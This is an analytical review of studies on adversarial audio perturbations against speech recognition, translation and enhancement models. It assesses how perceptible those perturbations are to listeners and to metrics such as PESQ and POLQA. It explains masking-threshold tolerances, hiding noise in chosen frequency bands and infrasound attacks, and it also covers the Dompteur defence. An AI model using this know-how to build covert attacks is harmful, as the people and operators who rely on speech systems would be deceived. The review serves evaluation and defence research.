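### Did the two kinds of noise have the same energy?

The paper's main text says the random noise had the same "magnitude" as the perturbations, while the appendix says it had the same energy. If "magnitude" meant only the same ε, random noise could have scored better at ε = 0.01 because it was quieter. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the noise level falls by about 20 dB and the PESQ score for random noise rises by about 1.2 points, or 0.06 points per decibel. At that rate, a 4.8 dB mismatch would account for nearly all of the 0.3-point gap.

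The table contains some evidence against this explanation. If Liu and colleagues had drawn the random noise from the same range each time, its average scores should have stayed nearly constant across the four rows for each ε, since the 12 original recordings were the same. But at ε = 0.1, the PESQ score for random noise falls from 1.45 to 1.36 and its VSIM from 0.591 to 0.559 as the number of languages increases. The scores for the adversarial versions fall too. Liu and colleagues therefore probably scaled the random noise to each perturbation, as described in the appendix, and perturbations computed for more languages probably had slightly more energy.

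The paper doesn't specify which version of PESQ it used, which may also matter. Narrowband PESQ strongly weakens sound above 3,100 Hz, where white noise has about 61% of its energy but noise spread evenly from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz has only 30%. The narrowband version would therefore filter out more of the white noise, which might give white noise an advantage it wouldn't have with people listening on headphones.

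The adversarial version scores much higher than the white-noise version on VSIM-E, but on VSIM, which uses an unrelated encoder, it scores no higher at two of the three strengths. One possible reason is that VSIM-E's Seamless encoder relies on frequencies above 4,000 Hz, which white noise covers and the filtered perturbation does not. Another is that the encoder has something in common with the translation model under attack. Neither explanation would show that people hear the voice as better preserved in the adversarial version.

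### The listeners' verdict

Liu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate the recordings, and for this test they specify that the baseline was white noise with the same energy as each perturbation. The listeners rated the adversarial versions higher at all three strengths, and the differences were largest at the higher strengths.

This is better evidence of how the recordings sound than any of the computed scores, and it contradicts PESQ at ε = 0.01. The disagreement might arise because listeners could hear the high-frequency part of the white noise, which PESQ leaves out if the researchers used the narrowband version.

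However, the rating scale combined quality with comprehension:

| Rating | Description given to listeners, in short |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very high quality, clear and fully comprehensible |
| 4 | Clear, with minor defects at most |
| 3 | Meets minimum standards, content understandable |
| 2 | Noticeable defects, content difficult to understand |
| 1 | Incomprehensible because of severe distortion |

A listener who understands every word but finds the noise horrible has no obvious rating to give on this scale. The scale also can't show whether people detected the perturbation, since a 4 covers recordings with either no defects or minor ones.

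The listeners' preference for the filtered perturbations over white noise is more surprising when it comes to comprehension, because white noise might be expected to hide fewer of the words. STOI, which estimates whether people can make out the words, uses only frequencies up to about 4,300 Hz, and white noise has half its energy above 4,000 Hz. Between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, it is about 4 dB weaker than filtered noise of equal energy. The listeners may have found the high-pitched hiss unpleasant, or the perturbations may have done less damage below 1,000 Hz.

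The paper plots the ratings but doesn't give the averages, so the size of the preference is hard to judge, especially at ε = 0.01, where the differences were smaller.

### The filter or the structure

Liu and colleagues attribute their results to the filter, which keeps the perturbations out of very high and very low frequencies. This is plausible, because speech often doesn't mask high-pitched noise. But anyone can filter random noise to the same range, and if the explanation is right, it should then sound about as good as the adversarial perturbation. In that case, the study shows that noise between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz sounds better than white noise, but not that adversarial noise sounds better than random noise in the same range.

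White noise is a weak opponent in general. *The Simulated 13dB Miracle*, a programming notebook, gives a recipe for recreating the demonstration by Johnston and Brandenburg, in which white noise sounded far worse than noise hidden under music:

1. Compress a recording as an MP3 at 64 kilobits a second, then decode it.
2. Line up the decoded version with the original, to remove any delay.
3. Subtract one from the other to get the noise that the compression added.
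4. Generate white noise with the same power and add it to the original.

The same steps produce an equal-energy baseline for a perturbation. The second step is important if a tool delays the speech by even a few milliseconds. Without it, the difference would contain much of the speech itself, and the random noise would be far too loud.

The noise an MP3 encoder adds isn't designed to fool a speech recogniser, so if it sounds better than white noise of equal energy, the reason can't be that it is adversarial. According to Stereophile, the well-hidden noise in the original demonstration constantly shifted in frequency to follow the music.

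Liu and colleagues also generated short pieces of music that a translation model mistakes for a chosen sentence, and had listeners rate each piece against white noise of equal energy. The music scored higher, but this comparison was even easier to win, because most people would prefer almost any tune to equally strong static. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the attack had damaged the music.

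A researcher needs at least two more versions of each recording to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the structure. One contains white noise filtered to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. The filter removes five-eighths of the energy, so the researcher must then amplify the noise by about 4.3 dB to restore it. The other contains spectrum-matched noise, which has exactly the same distribution of energy over frequency as the perturbation. This version is needed because a perturbation may be much stronger at 1,500 Hz than at 3,500 Hz, while the filtered white noise is equally strong at both.

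Here is how the results might look, with invented ratings:

| Noise added to the recording | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| White noise filtered to 1,000–4,000 Hz | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Spectrum-matched noise | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In both cases the perturbation sounds better than white noise, so a study with only that baseline would report an improvement. In case A, the filter accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8-point improvement and the detailed spectrum for the other 0.1, so the rest of the structure makes no difference. In case B, the rest of the structure makes the recording sound worse by 0.4 points. That could happen if the perturbation chirped or warbled, as with the listener who thought there were birds behind the Bach cello suite.

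### Making spectrum-matched noise

A Fourier transform turns a signal into a set of tones, each with a strength and a phase. The phase specifies where in its cycle the tone starts. To make spectrum-matched noise, the researcher keeps the strengths and randomises the phases. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which deals with how brain activity follows natural sounds, describes this technique as phase scrambling:

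1. Calculate the Fourier transform of the perturbation, which gives a complex number Dₖ for each frequency. Its size |Dₖ| is the strength of the tone and its angle is the phase.
2. Replace each angle with a random one, without changing the size. Call the results Rₖ.
3. The transform lists most tones twice, as a positive and a negative frequency. Give the two entries opposite angles, so that the final samples contain no imaginary part. Leave the entries for zero and the highest frequency unchanged, since they have no partner.
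4. Transform back to get the noise r.

The energy stays exactly the same. Two different tones in the transform multiply to an average of zero over the N samples, so the energy of the whole signal is the sum of the energies of its tones. This is Parseval's theorem, and it gives

Σ rₜ² = (1/N) · Σ |Rₖ|² = (1/N) · Σ |Dₖ|² = Σ δₜ²

The middle step holds because the procedure changes only the angles. It also holds for each frequency separately, so the noise has the same energy as the perturbation in every critical band.

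For example, the four-sample perturbation (4, 0, 0, 0) is a click, and its Fourier transform is (4, 4, 4, 4). Rotating the second value by 90 degrees and its partner, the fourth, by −90 degrees gives (4, 4i, 4, −4i), and the samples become (2, −2, 2, 2). The energy is still 16 and each frequency still has strength 4, but the sound now spreads over the whole recording and its peak has halved.

The example also shows the main weakness of phase scrambling. According to the paper on brain activity, randomising the phases destroys features such as sudden onsets. This matters when a perturbation is quiet in the pauses. Suppose a perturbation has an RMS amplitude of 0.004 during eight seconds of speech and is silent during two seconds of pauses. Phase scrambling spreads its energy over all ten seconds at an RMS of about 0.0036. The noise during speech is only 1 dB quieter, but the pauses now contain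 hiss 11 dB above a background RMS of 0.001. Listeners would probably prefer the adversarial version simply because it adds no noise to the pauses.

The problem is smaller for a perturbation that is already steady, like the hiss in *TransferBreaker*. For others, the researcher can cut the perturbation into short segments and randomise the phases within each one. *Contributions of the breathing waveform and residual fluctuations to power and higher-order* (2026), a study of the plasma from a spacecraft thruster, used this kind of control, which kept the strength at every frequency in every segment. For speech, noise made this way would follow the perturbation's changes in loudness and frequency. Joining overlapping segments may change the energy slightly, so the researcher would then need to rescale the noise.

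The plasma researchers made 200 random versions of each record and used the 95th percentile of their results as a threshold. A program can score 200 versions of a speech recording, which would be too many for listeners to rate. If a perturbed recording gets a higher PESQ score than 95% of its matched random versions, its advantage is unlikely to come from a chance draw of noise.

### What could still sound different

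Noise with the same long-term spectrum as an adversarial perturbation can still differ from it in how its level fluctuates. *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations on phoneme-in-noise* (2024) masked the nonsense words "aba" and "ada" with three noises that had nearly the same long-term spectrum. One was ordinary white noise, and the other two had stronger slow fluctuations in level, mostly below about 35 per second. If a control had to match only the long-term spectrum, any of the three would qualify.

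Segments of about 30 milliseconds would preserve many of these slow fluctuations, leaving mainly the faster ones unmatched. The faster ones may matter less for perturbations that cover a wide range of frequencies. In *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals*, almost steady noise hid a tone less well than ordinary noise when the noise was narrower than a critical band, but equally well when it was wider. The paper concludes that the ear's filters restore the fluctuations, because each filter passes a narrow slice of the noise, and that slice fluctuates even if the total doesn't.

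Noise from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz covers about nine critical bands. If the finding carries over, a perturbation in this range should sound much like random noise with the same spectrum and the same slow changes in level. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how well noise hides a tone, not how well speech hides noise. The finding also wouldn't apply to a perturbation made of a few whistle-like tones.

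### Hiss, altered voices and everyday sounds

A perturbation doesn't have to sound like noise at all. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, compared three kinds of added or altered sound while controlling their energy relative to the speech. They started with 30 recordings of 5 to 15 seconds and made 90 altered versions, 30 of each kind:

- **Noise.** Gaussian noise at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB.
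- **Altered speech.** The speaker's own voice at a different pitch, added to the original, or the original at between half and twice its normal speed.
- **Environmental sounds.** Wind, waves, engines, whistling, pets, musical instruments and similar sounds.

Thirty students compared each altered version with its original and rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 to 7. Environmental sounds got the best ratings overall. For noise, the average rating rose steadily as the noise got weaker. For the other two kinds, the average rating didn't follow the energy closely, and versions at 10 to 15 dB sometimes scored better than versions at 15 to 20 dB. With only 30 clips of each kind spread over several levels, that reversal may depend on which sounds fell into each range.

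Across all 90 clips, the linear correlation between the energy ratio and the ratings was only 0.04. For noise alone, the ℓ2 norm, another measure of energy, had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the ratings, so listeners almost always gave lower ratings to stronger noise. Over all three kinds of sound, that correlation was only −0.37. Energy can therefore be a good guide to which of two hisses is worse but a poor one for comparing different kinds of sound, such as a hiss and a passing car.

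The results for noise are less clear than this suggests, since the energy ratio had a linear correlation of only 0.25 with the ratings, compared with −0.77 for the ℓ2 norm. The two measures can give different results when recordings differ in loudness and length, but the gap is surprisingly large for noise that ranged over 30 dB.

Because the question is about whether the voices match, a listener who hears waves crashing behind a familiar voice can reasonably give it a 7. Pitch-shifted speech scores badly almost by definition, since it adds what sounds like a second person. The study is therefore good evidence that the kind of sound affects whether a voice still seems to match, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice environmental sounds.

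Duan and colleagues also ran this test with ordinary Gaussian noise and recorded sounds, before computing any perturbations from them. An attack that mixes several sounds and changes their pitch to fool a speaker-recognition system may sound less natural than a single recording of a stream. The students never heard the optimised attacks. The researchers estimated the ratings for those with a model fitted to the students' answers.

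## Can a perturbation be hidden by choosing its frequencies?

During a vowel, white noise is easiest to hear above 4,000 Hz, where the vowel has almost no energy to cover it. Someone computing a perturbation can keep its energy out of that range, either by varying its frequencies with the speech or by using one fixed range, such as the 1,000 to 4,000 Hz in the speech translation study.

### A limit that follows the speech

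Researchers account for the speech by calculating a masking threshold, usually with a method close to model 1 from the MP3 standard. They divide the recording into cells, each covering one frequency in one short frame. In each cell, they subtract the masking threshold, H, from the perturbation's level, D, both in decibels, to get the excess, D − H.

A strict limit requires D ≤ H everywhere, so that the model rates the whole perturbation as inaudible. A tolerance λ relaxes it:

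D ≤ H + λ

Even a moderate-looking tolerance, such as λ = 20 dB, allows a lot of noise. For a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold under model 1 is 62 dB, so the noise at that frequency may reach 82 dB, which is 12 dB stronger than the tone meant to hide it.

Other researchers use a penalty instead of a limit. Qin and colleagues averaged the excess over all frequencies in a frame, counting any cell below the threshold as zero:

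penalty = average of max(D − H, 0)

If four cells have excesses of −10, −5, 2 and 20 dB, the penalty is (0 + 0 + 2 + 20) ÷ 4 = 5.5. The perturbation is chosen both to keep this penalty small and to mislead the speech recogniser. When these goals conflict, some noise can stay above the threshold, so a paper that uses a masking threshold has not necessarily kept its perturbations below it.

The average also doesn't show how the excess is distributed. Four cells that each exceed the threshold by 5.5 dB have the same penalty as the four above, where nearly all of the excess is in one cell. The single 20 dB excess could be worse, because by Johnston's rule people hear noise exposed in any one critical band.

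### The first listening tests

Schönherr and colleagues tried tolerances from 0 to 50 dB on 72 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They reported the mean excess over all cells, again counting cells below the threshold as zero. (One of the paper's formulas has the sign reversed, as H − D, but the text describes noise above the threshold.) They also reported the SNR:

| Tolerance λ | Mean excess | SNR |
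|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Even with no tolerance, the perturbations exceeded the threshold by 3.1 dB on average, partly because changing one cell also changes its neighbours.

The best setting depends on which of the two measures is used. Lowering the tolerance from 20 dB to 0 reduces the mean excess by 2.4 dB, but it also reduces the SNR by 2.4 dB, so the perturbation has more energy but less of it is exposed. One likely reason is that a stricter limit needs more rounds of computation, each of which can add noise. The comparison isn't exact, because the mean excess covers every recording and the SNR covers only those where the perturbation worked.

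Thirty people then took a MUSHRA test on headphones in a soundproofed room, and the researchers kept the ratings of 27. The test used nine recordings, three each of speech, music and twittering birds. For every recording, listeners rated the versions without a masking limit lowest, and significantly lower than the versions with one. But they usually rated the original above all the perturbed versions. The exception was one recording of birds, where the versions with a masking limit often scored over 80 and close to the original.

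The 0 dB tolerance had a slightly higher average rating than 20 or 40 dB, though only the difference between 0 and 40 dB was statistically significant. This order fits the mean excess better than the SNR, but the support is weak because listeners may not have heard any difference between 0 and 20 dB.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of frequencies. The perturbations without a masking limit also had the lowest SNR, by 2 to 6 dB, so they may have sounded worse partly because there was more noise. Comparing perturbations of equal energy would have separated the two effects.

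In a separate test, 22 people transcribed original and perturbed speech with almost identical error rates, 12.59% and 12.61%. They also heard some of the perturbations alone, and nobody wrote down any words. The error rates show that the perturbations left the original speech intelligible. The blank transcripts are weaker evidence that the perturbations contained nothing speech-like, because people can hear more than they manage to transcribe.

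Qin and colleagues ran the same three questions twice, in 2019. The first set of perturbations only had to work when a computer read the file directly. The second set also had to survive the simulated echoes of many different rooms, and these needed to be much stronger. Each set included versions with and without the masking penalty:

| Listeners' answers | Direct, no penalty | Direct, with penalty | Room-robust, no penalty | Room-robust, with penalty |
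|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in the perturbed recording | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Heard noise in the clean recording | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| Called the pair different | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |

The penalty made the perturbations less audible in both sets. The direct ones became hard to hear, but most people still heard the room-robust ones. With the penalty, d′ calculated from the noise question is about 0.14 for the direct perturbations and 2.5 for the room-robust ones. When listeners had to pick the original, which is a fairer test of perturbations that go unnoticed only when heard alone, the values are 0.58 and 1.7.

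Shaping the noise can therefore hide only as much of it as the speech covers at each moment. A perturbation that needs more energy than this has to exceed the threshold somewhere. Qin and colleagues describe a tradeoff between making perturbations robust and imperceptible, which fits this explanation.

With practice, the listeners also got slightly better at telling perturbed recordings from clean ones. They did about 3 percentage points better in the second half of the test, after hearing ten or so examples, and more practice might help further.

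### When more noise gets a better score

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, added a penalty that gives each cell's energy a weight:

weight = 10^(−0.06 · H)

With an exponent of 0, the penalty would measure the noise's plain energy, as SNR does. With an exponent of 0.1, it would measure the noise relative to the masking threshold, as the noise-to-mask ratio does. The value of 0.06 is a compromise. If the threshold rises by 10 dB, the same noise adds about a quarter as much to the penalty. Unlike the penalty Qin and colleagues used, this one never drops to zero, so it still discourages noise that is already below the threshold.

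On 100 recordings, the weighting lowered the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbations had about 2.4 times as much energy. Yet the quality predicted by PESQ rose from 3.3 to 4.0. This is cleaner evidence that choosing frequencies helps than the 2018 MUSHRA test, because lower energy can't explain the improvement.

Szurley and Kolter ran no listening test and presented PESQ as a way to avoid one. With a stronger weighting, the PESQ score came close to its maximum of 4.5, and they concluded that a listener would hear no difference from the original. The score can't support that conclusion, because PESQ doesn't penalise noise in its dead zone, and some of that noise is audible.

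These scores may also overstate the improvement. The paper's spectrograms show that a strong weighting moved most of the perturbation to high frequencies, especially when nobody was speaking. If Szurley and Kolter used narrowband PESQ, some of the improvement came from moving the noise to frequencies that the metric barely measures. People might still hear it as a faint hiss in the pauses.

### Moving the limit down

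If people can hear perturbations close to the calculated threshold, the threshold may be too high. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that remove background noise from speech, as in video calls. They lowered the threshold by 12 dB throughout and made it a firm cap on every cell instead of a penalty.

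They also included masking over time. A loud sound raised the threshold at the same frequency for up to 20 milliseconds before it and 100 milliseconds after it, which made room for more noise. On one recording, they could lower the threshold by 12 dB with this masking but by only 8.4 dB without it, for the same effect on the network.

The researchers judged several settings by ear:

| Change to the threshold | What the researchers heard |
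|---|---|
| None, as in the 2019 study | The most noticeable artefacts |
| Lowered by about 6 dB, for simulated playback in a room | Slight crackling |
| Lowered by 8 dB | Audible crackling |
| Lowered by 12 or 16 dB | The crackling faded as the limit tightened, then disappeared |

These are informal judgments by people who knew what they were listening for, and the room recordings aren't directly comparable with the others. But the result agrees well with research on masking. Lowering model 1's threshold by 12 to 16 dB puts it 20 to 24 dB below a tone at 1,000 Hz, close to the threshold Johnston's formula gives.

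Most of the computed scores did not reflect the crackling. Only NISQA showed a significant difference in the quality of the perturbed speech across the 8, 12 and 16 dB settings. Schwarzer and colleagues took this to mean that even the loosest of these settings does very little damage, but the metrics could equally be insensitive to brief crackles.

For a formal ABX test, they lowered the threshold by 16 dB and let masking after a loud sound fade twice as fast. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers each heard 12 pairs of five-second clips, all with room echo and some background noise. The listeners got 59% right on average, and the results varied a lot between people and between clips.

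The paper calls the perturbations "generally imperceptible" because 59% was not significantly above chance (the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval was 47.8%). The test accounted for the 180 answers coming from only 15 people and 12 pairs of clips. A simpler test that treated the answers as independent would have found a significant result (p ≈ 0.01).

That supports the much weaker claim that we can't be sure anyone heard the perturbation. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, the true rate could be close to 70%. ABX is also a hard task, so even a true rate of 59% would correspond to about 76% when listeners pick the original from a pair.

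The test also included two pairs to check that listeners were paying attention. The perturbations in these pairs came from a threshold raised by 16 dB, so the limit was 32 dB looser than in the real trials. Passing this check shows that a listener can hear an obvious perturbation, but not that their headphones were good enough to reveal a faint one. The researchers recommended headphones but didn't require them.

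### Why a stricter tolerance can sound worse

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, returned to the 2018 method with its adjustable tolerance. They compared 100 noisy speech recordings with perturbed versions of the same recordings, using POLQA, SNR and ESTOI, an extended version of the STOI intelligibility measure. For one type of speech enhancement network, with the same upper limit on total energy throughout, the averages were:

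| Tolerance λ | POLQA | ESTOI | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 2.72 | 0.65 | 8.2 dB |
| 40 dB | 2.98 | 0.67 | 10.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 3.19 | 0.70 | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 3.05 | 0.72 | 12.1 dB |
| 0 dB | 2.55 | 0.69 | 7.9 dB |

POLQA and SNR both peak at 20 dB, though one would expect quality to improve all the way down the table. The strictest setting has a lower POLQA score than no masking limit. The SNR in the 2018 study also peaked at 20 dB.

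This is probably because the tolerance controls how freely each cell may change during the computation but doesn't cap the noise. With λ = 0, the perturbation rarely achieved its purpose, so the computation may have kept adding energy until it reached the overall limit. Reporting "λ = 0" describes only the procedure, so researchers still need to measure how much of the finished perturbation is above the threshold.

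Tightening the limit on the perturbation's total energy improved POLQA much more than any choice of tolerance had. Makarov and colleagues kept the tolerance at 20 dB and tightened the energy limit in two steps. The average SNR rose from 12.9 to 21.2 and then 32.5 dB, and POLQA rose from 3.19 to 4.03 and then 4.59.

Perturbations had to be stronger for a network that generates speech by gradual denoising. At a tolerance of 20 dB and the original energy limit, the SNR was 7.9 dB and the POLQA score was 2.80. The same tolerance can therefore produce quite different sounds, depending on how much energy it takes to mislead the model.

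The study included no listening test, and its figures are harder to interpret because the "original" recordings already contained background noise, which ranged from slightly stronger than the speech to 17.5 dB weaker. This noise can help hide a perturbation. It also raises the reported SNR, because the study divided the combined power of speech and background by the power of the perturbation. If speech and background are equally strong, the ratio of speech alone to perturbation is 3 dB lower than the reported SNR.

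### Removing what people can't hear

*Dompteur* (2021) uses the same psychoacoustics for defence. It deletes the parts of a recording that people can't hear before the speech recogniser processes the sound, along with any perturbation hidden there. An attacker who knows this has to put the perturbation where people can hear it.

Dompteur's psychoacoustic filter deletes every cell whose level is below the masking threshold plus an adjustable offset. A band-pass filter also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers then computed new perturbations that took both filters into account, for 50 recordings at each setting, and kept the least noisy successful version of each:

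| System | Recordings where a perturbation worked | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, perturbation with a masking limit | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, offset 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, offset 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, offset 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, offset 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, offset 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
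| Dompteur, offset 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none |

The paper's headline result is that the defence forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. That is the difference between the first row and the row for a 12 dB offset, so it rests on two recordings. At a 6 dB offset, where most perturbations still worked, the difference is 13.4 dB. This smaller figure has much better evidence behind it, and noise stronger than the speech is hard to miss.

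The defence makes the recogniser less accurate on ordinary speech. At an offset of 14 dB, its error rate was 7.8%, compared with 5.6% when it used only the band-pass filter. A large offset deletes some audible sounds that help to identify words.

Errors in the masking model matter less for Dompteur than for someone trying to hide a perturbation. If the model sets the threshold too high, a perturbation just below it may be audible. The same error would make Dompteur delete more than it needed to, which pushes the attacker's noise further into the audible range.

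The band-pass filter alone had much less effect. The researchers switched off the psychoacoustic filter and tried six frequency ranges, from 300–7,000 Hz down to 500–3,000 Hz, with 20 recordings each. Average segmental SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB. As the range narrowed, the perturbation moved into the remaining frequencies, with about the same energy.

Restricting a perturbation to frequencies below 3,000 Hz might make it less audible at the same segmental SNR, because it keeps the noise out of the high frequencies where vowels are weak. The figures for the six ranges don't show whether it does, because segmental SNR doesn't take frequency into account.

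Segmental SNR was also misleading across different kinds of recording. At an offset of 12 dB, it averaged 1.9 dB for music and −12.3 dB for birdsong, although the researchers describe the two as sounding similarly distorted. They think the difference comes from the music's larger swings in level.

A better check was a MUSHRA test taken by 355 people recruited online. The paper reports that listeners could easily distinguish the perturbations made for Dompteur both from clean recordings and from perturbations made for the ordinary recogniser. For speech, the version people heard and their age, gender and language together accounted for about 82% of the variation in their quality ratings. Adding the type of device they used raised this only to 82.1%, so the differences were large enough to hear on whatever equipment people had.

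### One fixed range

A fixed filter is simpler than a masking threshold, which has to be computed for each recording. Speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, so one option is an equaliser that strengthens the perturbation there and weakens it at higher frequencies.

In the earlier example of the word "sat", white noise at 39 dB was 20 dB above the masking threshold around 7,000 Hz during the vowel. Suppose the total stays at 39 dB but the noise's power per hertz falls by 6 dB with every doubling of frequency between 100 and 8,000 Hz. The level in the critical band around 7,000 Hz then drops from 31 to 13 dB, only 2 dB above the threshold.

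However, the tilt moves energy to low frequencies, raising the noise in the band around 200 Hz from 20 to 33 dB. The strong low tones of a vowel can mask that, but an "s" has almost no energy there, so a fixed tilt that suits the average spectrum of speech can't suit every sound. During the "s" and in pauses, the noise would be about 20 dB above the threshold in quiet, and a listener with good headphones in a quiet room might hear a rumble instead of a hiss.

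Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, used a wave between 5 and 20 Hz to try to disrupt models that answer questions about recordings. People usually can't hear below 20 Hz, so the perturbation could in principle go unnoticed even in silence, without speech to cover it.

In a test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise was in recordings, from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). The perturbed recordings averaged 1.33 and the clean ones 1.17, with a median of 1 for both. The 0.16 difference would result if about 18 students rated the perturbed version one point higher and the rest rated the two the same.

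The paper supports this with an "audible noise ratio":

ratio = perturbation energy from 20 Hz to 8,000 Hz ÷ total perturbation energy

The ratio was 0.06% to 0.08%, compared with more than 98.9% for the other kinds of noise in the study. The ratio wasn't zero because a wave that starts, stops and changes frequency can't stay entirely within 5 to 20 Hz.

This ratio compares the perturbation only with itself. A share of 0.08% is 10 · log₁₀(0.0008) ≈ −31 dB, so the audible part is 31 dB weaker than the whole perturbation. How it compares with the speech depends on the strength of the perturbation:

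| Whole perturbation, compared with the speech | Part above 20 Hz, compared with the speech |
|---|---|
| 20 dB weaker | 51 dB weaker |
| Equal | 31 dB weaker |
| 20 dB stronger | 11 dB weaker |
| 32 dB stronger | 1 dB stronger |

An attacker could keep doubling the amplitude until the part above 20 Hz became easy to hear, and the ratio would not change. The ratio also treats all frequencies above 20 Hz alike. If the part above 20 Hz is mostly just above it, that part would be hard to hear, because the formula for the threshold in quiet gives about 83 dB at 20 Hz and 60 dB at 30 Hz.

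The paper gives the strength of its perturbations as an RMS amplitude of 4, without a unit. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, that would be 32 dB stronger than speech with an RMS of 0.1, as in the last row of the table, and it wouldn't fit in an ordinary audio file without rescaling or clipping. In 16-bit units, it would be 58 dB weaker than the speech. Neither reading fits well with the listeners' ratings, which averaged 3.75 or higher for the other kinds of noise at the same RMS. Noise 32 dB above the speech should have scored close to 7, and most people would barely hear noise 58 dB below it.

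Those ratings allow a rough check. The least noticeable of the other noises scored 3.75, close to "slightly noticeable" on the scale, and had almost all of its energy in the audible range. The 5 to 20 Hz perturbation had about 31 dB less energy in that range. So it is quite believable that the students heard almost nothing above 20 Hz at the strength and volume used in this test.

The listeners could have heard sound from 5 to 20 Hz only if their equipment played it. They used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well these reproduced such low frequencies. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that a laptop or phone loudspeaker could produce the required level. The experiments they cite as proof that such sound can travel through air used special equipment, including a rotary subwoofer.

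Many of the students may therefore have heard speech with most of the perturbation missing. Their ratings are good evidence that someone could play the file on everyday equipment without noticing much noise, but poor evidence about the attack the paper describes, in which a separate source sends the wave through the air while a person is talking. That source would have to be powerful enough for a microphone to pick up the wave, and people in the room would be exposed to the full 5 to 20 Hz sound, along with any rattling or distortion it caused. The researchers simulated what the microphone would receive and never played the wave in a room with listeners.

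Such a perturbation is also easy to remove, because speech has almost no energy below 20 Hz. Dompteur's band-pass filter, which discards everything below 200 Hz, would delete nearly all of it. A perturbation hidden under the speech is harder to filter out because it uses the same frequencies as the speech.
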